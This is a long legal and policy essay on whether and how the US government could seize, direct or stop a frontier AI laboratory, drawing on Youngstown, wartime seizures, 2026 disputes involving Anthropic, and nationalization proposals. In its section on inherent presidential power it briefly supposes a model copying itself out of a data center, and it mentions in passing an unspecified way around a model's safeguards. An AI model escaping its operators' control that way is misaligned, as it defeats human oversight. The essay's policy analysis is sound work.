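Lawyers disagree about what the Pentagon was demanding, and the answer would probably have decided the case. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, describe the threat as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety architecture. Rozenshtein thinks the government more likely wanted the existing Claude without the restrictions in Anthropic's contract. Press accounts that officials wanted to use the software "anyway" fit his description better.

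If the government wanted only different terms, it could argue that Claude has the same weights and abilities with or without the contract's restrictions, and that the president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells an unrestricted Claude to nobody. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power favored the government.

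He seems right about the wording, but the laboratory could cite history in reply. In the Korean War, officials used the allocation power to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian buyers, which is different from rewriting a seller's conditions of use.

Forced retraining would be harder to defend. Some federal agencies believe they can make a company accept orders for things it doesn't normally supply, but Baker argues that Congress should have written so large a power clearly and did not. The government's regulations partly support him, since they let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. This gives a laboratory limited protection, because the department could remove it when the laboratory needed it most.

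The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order this, but the FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a law that fills gaps in court procedure. The Defense Production Act expressly grants the government power over industry, so the government would start with a stronger case.

Retraining a model also raises a First Amendment question that the steel companies did not face. If a laboratory's choices about how a model should respond are editorial choices, an order to change them might compel the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle goes. The First Amendment does not protect a data center in this way, and it probably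 does not protect a laboratory from a simple order for priority access.

Bullock expected that a laboratory that received a formal order would comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, because willful refusal is a crime under the Act. The steel company presidents did the same in 1952.

### Section 18 and the problem of "articles"

Of the three statutes, only Section 18 would let the government take possession of an American company's plant in peacetime. A related law in Title 10 of the US Code applies only in war or when war is imminent.

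The wording of section 18 suits a steel mill much better than a laboratory. The government must order "articles or materials", and the plant or other facility must be capable of producing them. A laboratory could argue that access to a model is a service and that weights are only data. It could cite *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), in which a federal appeals court held that digital files sent into the country were not "articles" under a trade law, because the word meant material things. That decision wouldn't bind a judge reading section 18, because it interpreted a different statute, but both statutes use the word "articles".

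The government could reply that weights on a disk are as much a product as a printed manual, and that Congress in 1948 wanted the armed forces to have what they needed. The Seventh Circuit accepted a similar argument about a statute's purpose when it held that handling goods was "production". The government would have a harder case with a training run than with finished weights, because it would have to order a model that does not yet exist and set a deadline for it. If the laboratory missed the deadline, that might show only that research is unpredictable.

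### Making a laboratory stop

Section 18 would not help a president who thought a training run was dangerous, because its purpose is to get things produced.

The Defense Production Act might do more, because a president could use it to allocate a data center's capacity to military work, leaving the laboratory without the computers for its training run. In 1942 the War Production Board used similar powers over scarce materials to close most of the country's gold mines, hoping that the miners and equipment would move to mining metals needed for the war. The owners sued for compensation. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing, because it had neither occupied the mines nor used them.

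That precedent would support an order that moved scarce chips to defense work, but it would be much weaker support for an order that left them idle, because the government would not be allocating them to anyone. The Act also places restrictions on using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The pending bill, as printed by Congress, would normally limit such control to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days.

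*Central Eureka* also suggests that a laboratory could lose more money under a stop order than under a seizure. The Pewee Coal Company recovered some of its losses because the government had taken possession of its mine. A laboratory that kept its buildings, staff and weights but had to abandon a billion-dollar training run might recover nothing.

### IEEPA and the tariff ruling

IEEPA gives the president the broadest powers to forbid things, but it is mainly a law about foreigners. The emergency must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and the president can block property only if a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in it. He can confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners involved in them.

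If a laboratory had foreign investors and customers, a president could use IEEPA to freeze a hostile government's shares or prohibit certain sales abroad. However, the law protects the export of "informational materials", and it is unsettled whether model weights qualify. Freezing shares would not give the government control of the company. Using IEEPA to seize an American-owned laboratory would mean ignoring the limits Congress wrote into the law, which would fit Jackson's weakest category of presidential power.

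The Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) makes a stretched reading even less likely to succeed. It came on February 20, four days before Hegseth met Amodei. Trump had used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world. The government relied heavily on the law's power to "regulate" importation, but the Court held 6–3 that this did not include the power to tax imports. The ruling removed both sets of tariffs before the Court, one based on an emergency over illegal drugs and the other on the trade deficit (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

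### *Youngstown* in the courts in 2025 and 2026

The Cato Institute's *IEEPA tariffs and Supreme Court* ranks the tariff decision with *Youngstown* among the most significant judicial rejections of executive power. Both presidents lost, but the justices were answering different questions. Truman admitted that no statute authorized his seizure of the steel mills. Trump relied on a statute, IEEPA, and lost because the Court held that it did not authorize tariffs. The tariff case therefore resembles Judge Sullivan's ruling for Montgomery Ward at least as much as it resembles the steel case.

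The six justices in the majority also disagreed about the reasoning. Three, including Chief Justice John Roberts, relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly if it means to grant a power of vast economic or political importance. The other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Rozenshtein expects the doctrine to help a laboratory that challenges a sweeping order under the Defense Production Act. It would probably help a laboratory less than it helped the importers, because that Act explicitly authorizes the government to direct private industry.

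Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine has no place in foreign affairs, where Congress regularly intends to give presidents wide discretion. Lawfare notes that Jackson's steel opinion offers him some support. A government defending the takeover of a laboratory would surely make the same argument, on the ground of national security. But Jackson would give a president the widest latitude only when using force against the outside world, and none when using it in an economic dispute at home. An order to protect weights from a foreign army's hackers looks more like the first case, while an order to an American company over its contract terms looks more like the second.

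Lower courts have used *Youngstown* more directly. In May 2025 Susan Illston, a federal judge in San Francisco, relied on it to block Trump's plans for mass layoffs across about twenty agencies. She reasoned that a president needs Congress's cooperation for changes on that scale. In July the Supreme Court let the planning go ahead while the lawsuit continued. A laboratory that won its first hearing could also have a higher court quickly suspend the order, as happened to the steel companies when an appeals court stayed Judge Pine's order within a day.

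The government collected the tariffs for about a year before the Supreme Court ruled. If a seized laboratory also took a year to win in court, its rivals might have overtaken it by then, because AI companies release new models every few months.

### Inherent power today

A president who seized a laboratory without a statute would face nearly the same argument that defeated Truman. Congress has passed laws for getting goods from unwilling companies, attached conditions to them, and let the old requisition power expire in 1953. A laboratory would argue that a president who bypassed those laws and conditions was acting against Congress's wishes. The government could answer that a decision from 1953 doesn't show what Congress thinks about AI. But section 18 is still in force, and under Justice Clark's opinion in the steel case, a president would have to use the procedure Congress provided.

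The president's position might be stronger if he only wanted to halt a laboratory's activity. No federal statute gives a clear procedure for stopping a domestic training run, so he could argue that Congress had left the matter open, which would put him in Jackson's "zone of twilight". Most of the justices in the *Youngstown* majority did not rule out presidential action in an emergency, such as if a model were copying itself out of a data center and Congress could not meet for several days. A court would probably look for the same immediate danger that Sullivan demanded in 1945 and expect the president to go to Congress at once. This is an inference from old opinions, since no court has considered such a case.

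### How a law on risky training would change the odds

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed a statute that would make much of this argument unnecessary. He called for mandatory risk assessments, testing by outsiders, evaluators inside laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. He had already called for a slowdown in September. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that he disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training. The proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

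If Congress passed a law about training the most capable models, a president who blocked a training run would move from the zone of twilight to the category where his power is greatest. The Montgomery Ward question, whether the law covers the company's activity, would also become much easier, because a laboratory could hardly argue that such a law did not cover its training run. In a framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering models capable of posing catastrophic risks and using revenue and spending thresholds to identify very large developers. Those developers would answer to an agency with authority to act on test results.

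A laboratory could still argue that its model fell below the threshold, that the agency had misread the tests, or that officials had skipped a required step. Since 2024, federal judges have interpreted unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency, so careless drafting would also give the laboratory a chance to win. It could raise a First Amendment objection too, but a temporary halt because of a cyberattack or bioweapon risk seems easier to defend than an order to train a model with different values.

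The proposed waiting period would be especially hard to challenge in court. The steel case went from the first hearing to a final ruling in 55 days, with the courts hurrying at every stage. At an ordinary pace, a wait of 60 to 90 days would end before an appeals court had read the briefs. Judges sometimes decide a dispute that has already ended if it is likely to recur and would always end too soon for review. A laboratory might therefore eventually win a ruling that applies to future waiting periods, but it would not recover the lost months.

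A law that let an agency block AI training but didn't mention taking possession of a laboratory could make a seizure harder to defend. A president who sent in federal managers would be going beyond the remedy Congress had chosen, much as Truman did when he seized the steel mills instead of using the Taft-Hartley Act. The laboratory's case would be stronger still if members of Congress had debated a seizure clause and voted it down, as the House did in 1947.

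## Managers, staff and physical control in a takeover of an AI laboratory

In 1944 and 1952 the government seized businesses to keep them running. It needed Montgomery Ward's clerks to serve customers and the steel companies' crews to tend the furnaces, so managers and workers could defeat a seizure by not working. A president who feared an AI model might instead want the laboratory to stop. The US government has never taken possession of an AI laboratory, so we can only infer from the older cases what would happen, and the inference is weakest where the government's purpose differs.

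### Ordering a laboratory to stop

An order to halt a training run would probably need much less cooperation than the seizures did, because the government would not have to find anyone to operate the machines. The War Production Board closed most of the country's gold mines in 1942 without having to occupy them.

A milder kind of stop order worked within hours in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers, and it began doing so that day. It said the order was a mistake. The officials' letter gave no details, but they seemed to be worried about a way around Fable's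 safeguards that Anthropic considered minor. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Anthropic obeyed the order while objecting to it, much as the steel presidents did in 1952, and the government needed neither soldiers nor a federal manager. But the order covered access to finished models, not training. Fable had hundreds of millions of users, so everyone would have known at once if Anthropic had left it running. Customers can't see whether a training run has stopped, so the government would need information from inside the company to know.

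The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) argues that the government could impose a pause now with little preparation. The simplest version would require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers with existing models. The paper says harsh penalties, interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to enforce this rule, though it prefers auditors with nearly the same access as employees.

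Its more flexible proposals need more help from inside the companies. One would let companies do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier, so auditors would have to decide which work counted as AI research. Another would cap the estimated risk of an existential catastrophe, perhaps at 1 percent a month for each company, and assessors could hardly estimate that risk without understanding the company's plans in detail.

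Under a stop order, employees would therefore matter mainly as witnesses. Sawyer needed hundreds of thousands of steelworkers to keep working, but a government checking that a training run had stopped might need only a few people willing to tell the truth. An executive thinking of defying the order would have to trust everyone who knew about the defiance to keep quiet. This inference assumes that the government protects those who speak up.

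### Weights, computers and people

A government that wanted to use a laboratory's models or develop new ones would need to control much more. The table gives a rough estimate of what each aim would require, inferred from how laboratories work today.

| Aim | Weights | Computers | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | Not needed | Proof that they are idle or doing permitted work | A few honest witnesses |
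| Use an existing model | A working copy | Enough to run it | A small team, possibly from another company |
| Develop the next model | Copies, along with training data and software | Very large clusters, often in other companies' data centers | Most of the leading researchers |

Unlike a store or a mill, a model's weights can be copied, so the government can take them without depriving the owner of them. The Army and Avery could not both run Montgomery Ward's Detroit stores, but the government and a laboratory could each run a copy of the same model. But to gain exclusive control, the government would have to account for every copy, including any that cloud companies held.

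A copied model would also lose its value quickly. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a 2026 essay by jhallard, who worked for several years on the technical side of a leading laboratory, estimates that a seized model would fall behind the best ones within about three months. Steel made under Sawyer in April, by contrast, was just as useful in June. A copied model might be enough for one urgent military task, but to stay ahead of its rivals, the government would need the people who could make the next model.

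An AI laboratory's computers often belong to another company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share filing, Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion. If soldiers occupied a laboratory's offices, the training run might continue in another company's building hundreds of miles away. To keep it going, the government would need that company's cooperation or a second seizure.

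The same arrangement could help the government enforce a stop order. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written in June 2026, cites press reports suggesting that Amazon's cloud business first alerted officials to the problem with Fable, and predicts that cloud companies may come to act almost as regulators. Because they control the machines, they might be able to carry out a stop order even if the laboratory refused. The nearest precedent is the truck drivers who refused to serve Montgomery Ward in April 1944 and crippled its mail-order business without entering the building. Unlike the drivers, who had no stake in the company, a cloud company may be one of the laboratory's investors and stand to lose billions in rent.

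Skilled people would be the hardest part of a laboratory to replace. In an essay, jhallard argues that nobody has a reliable recipe for an advanced model and that much of what a team knows is unwritten. The essay cites Meta, which hired leading researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but, in jhallard's view, had not caught up with the best American laboratories.

During the war the government replaced the owner of S. A. Woods with a maker of cotton machinery. The obvious replacement for an AI laboratory's owner would be a competitor, which could probably run an existing model easily. It would have more trouble continuing unfinished research that depended on the first laboratory's methods. The government would also be giving it a rival's most valuable secrets.

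The essay also imagines how a forced takeover might go wrong. The government makes Anthropic remove a model's refusals to do certain military work. The company complies but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and investors grow nervous. The government has to guarantee the company's debts and demands board seats in return. By the time officials have control, the best models are being made elsewhere.

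The essay makes clear that its scenario is invented, and a former insider may overrate how much depends on a few colleagues. The record from the 1940s supports part of the scenario. By George McNear's figures, the federal managers of his railroad needed many more people to provide little more service than he had provided. But the trains ran, which was all the government needed. A laboratory that only kept going at its old pace would fall behind, so the inefficiency that Washington accepted on a railroad could defeat the purpose of taking over a laboratory.

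### Proposals for nationalizing AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government takeover in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that as AI approached superhuman ability, the US government would be "at the helm" and the leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily". He put "voluntarily" in quotation marks himself, which suggests consent under pressure. If he is right, the heads of the laboratories would behave more like the steel presidents than like Sewell Avery.

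Security is one of the main arguments for such a project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judged that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. It cited the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's formal recommendation for a "Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work.

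Other writers expect the government to get what it wants without owning the laboratories. *Soft Nationalization* (2024) predicted that officials would add one form of control after another as their security concerns grew, and would nationalize a laboratory outright only as a last resort. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) described how the government might create a single project through compulsory contracts and control of computing power. If the government took most of the necessary computers for its own project, nobody else could train a leading model, even though every company remained privately owned.

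The older seizures give these predictions some support. General Byron left Avery at his desk, and Sawyer left the steel presidents in charge of everything except the terms of employment. Officials took only the control they thought they needed, partly because they could not have managed the rest. A government would have even more reason to limit its control of an AI laboratory, a much less familiar business, though that is again an inference.

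Events in 2026 have mostly followed the gradual path. The Cairo Review concluded in June that soft nationalization was "already underway". An executive order that month set up a voluntary arrangement under which laboratories could give the government access to new models 30 days before release. Sobhan reported that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. According to the Cairo Review article, the next stages are likely to be government permission for some training runs and releases, and then closer integration with classified work. Under that forecast, a takeover would become a serious option only if those measures failed or a crisis occurred, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a major training run that officials learned about too late.

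That June, President Trump said the government might take shares in leading AI companies, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). That would be almost the reverse of a wartime seizure, in which the owners kept all their shares but lost control of the business. A minority stake would give the government a share of the profits but no power to stop a training run.

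Critics of a single state project worry most that it would concentrate power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) called the question very unclear, but guessed that merging the Western efforts would do more harm than good for that reason. A later working note from Forethought tentatively favored an international project. Sharing control among several governments might answer part of the objection, but they would first have to agree on who could give orders to the staff.

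Another objection is that governments rarely need to own the technologies they depend on. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that armies rely on electricity, steel and computers even though private companies make most of them, and that large-scale nationalization is costly and unnecessary. The steel example partly undercuts this argument because Truman seized most of the industry in 1952, though he held the mills only briefly. A government can buy from private companies for decades and still take them over in an emergency.

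*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are leading AI policy astray. The comparison is poor for questions of control, because the wartime bomb project was a government program from early on, whereas a president today would have to take over companies that already have customers, investors and employees with other job offers.

Some recent takeover proposals have little to do with defense. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want public ownership so that the models serve democratic values instead of profit. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to take the companies without rescuing their owners. Market rejection looks remote for Anthropic at present, since by Mowshowitz's account it was profitable and had $131 billion on hand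 in October. If a laboratory did fail, its staff might resist a takeover less, because their shares would already have lost most of their value.

### Whether executives would serve

The steel presidents ran their mills under protest, while Avery refused to cooperate. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has acted somewhat like both. In February 2026 he turned down the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude, despite Hegseth's threats. In June his company obeyed the order on Fable the same day. The most likely reason for the difference is that Hegseth's demand concerned a contract, whereas the June letter was a formal legal order. If so, laboratory executives might resist threats but comply with orders and contest them afterward. But two episodes at one company are weak evidence, and neither required Amodei to run anything for the government.

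If a chief executive refused, the government might try to get the company to remove him. That worked at Air Associates in 1941, but Montgomery Ward's shareholders stood by Avery. Anthropic looks more like Montgomery Ward. A special class of share lets its founders run it more or less indefinitely, according to Mowshowitz, and together with the employees they can overrule the trust that is supposed to oversee the company's mission. Pressuring outside directors would probably achieve little as long as the founders agreed with one another.

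### Whose side the staff would take

In most of the older cases the union had something to gain from a seizure. Montgomery Ward's workers got their raises from the Army, and the steelworkers stayed on the job in April 1952 partly because Sawyer could raise their pay. AI researchers have no comparable reason to welcome federal managers. They are already well paid, they have no union contract for the government to impose, and many own shares that a takeover could make less valuable. To keep them working, the government would have to offer something else, and they might not all want the same thing.

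In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much power they had when they acted together. On November 17 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal, and most of the board left.

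The OpenAI revolt proves little about a government seizure. Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, so they could threaten to leave without risking unemployment, and many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The four directors they opposed had no power over them outside the company. Federal managers would have the law behind them and might also control the company the staff hoped to join. The revolt does suggest that legal authority over a laboratory gives little control if nearly everyone is prepared to leave, and a government that wanted the research to continue would face the same problem.

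Employees have since taken sides in a dispute with the government. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that they accused officials of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". The signers were defending a competitor's position while their own employers were reportedly negotiating for the work Anthropic had refused.

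Five months later, many people in the same industry signed "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, which called on the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. A copy of the list of signers made that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously.

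The letter is weak evidence about loyalty because signers did not have to choose between the government and their employer. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. A company statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* supported the letter's aim. The letter also asked for tools to slow the whole industry, not for the seizure of any company.

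The comments some signers left are more revealing. One OpenAI employee was "deeply wary of how any government might use technology this powerful". Another signer, at the startup Thinking Machines, complained that many proposals for a slowdown put control of AI into a few hands. John Schulman, that company's chief scientist, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. But an Anthropic employee called for binding regulation now. Only 70 people commented, so their views may not be typical even of the signers.

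Together, the two letters of 2026 suggest that employees would judge a government order by its purpose. Many might help with a pause that applied to every laboratory. Some of the same people might resign if federal managers told them to build weapons. Employees would find it harder to accept an order that stopped only their own laboratory, since competitors would pull ahead and could hire them. These are inferences from signatures, and signing a letter is much easier than giving up a job or defying a federal official.

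Automation may also be reducing the staff's power. One Anthropic researcher wrote beside his signature that a year earlier he had written his own code, but now he gave Claude general instructions and it ran the experiments. jhallard expects that if this continues, a laboratory that once depended on 200 irreplaceable researchers might come to depend on 15 executives, whom the government could pressure much more easily. A team as small as the Army's at Montgomery Ward might then be able to run a laboratory, though nobody yet knows whether models can replace the leading researchers' judgment.

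For now the government would have to persuade researchers to stay or penalize them for leaving. In 1944 General Byron tried to have uncooperative employees reclassified under the draft. The government could use visas the same way today, because many AI researchers are foreign citizens who need them to work in the United States. The threat might keep some researchers from quitting, but they could still work slowly, and others might take jobs abroad. Security rules could drive away more. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's own best models, and a similar rule after a takeover would shut out some of the people the government needed to build the next model.
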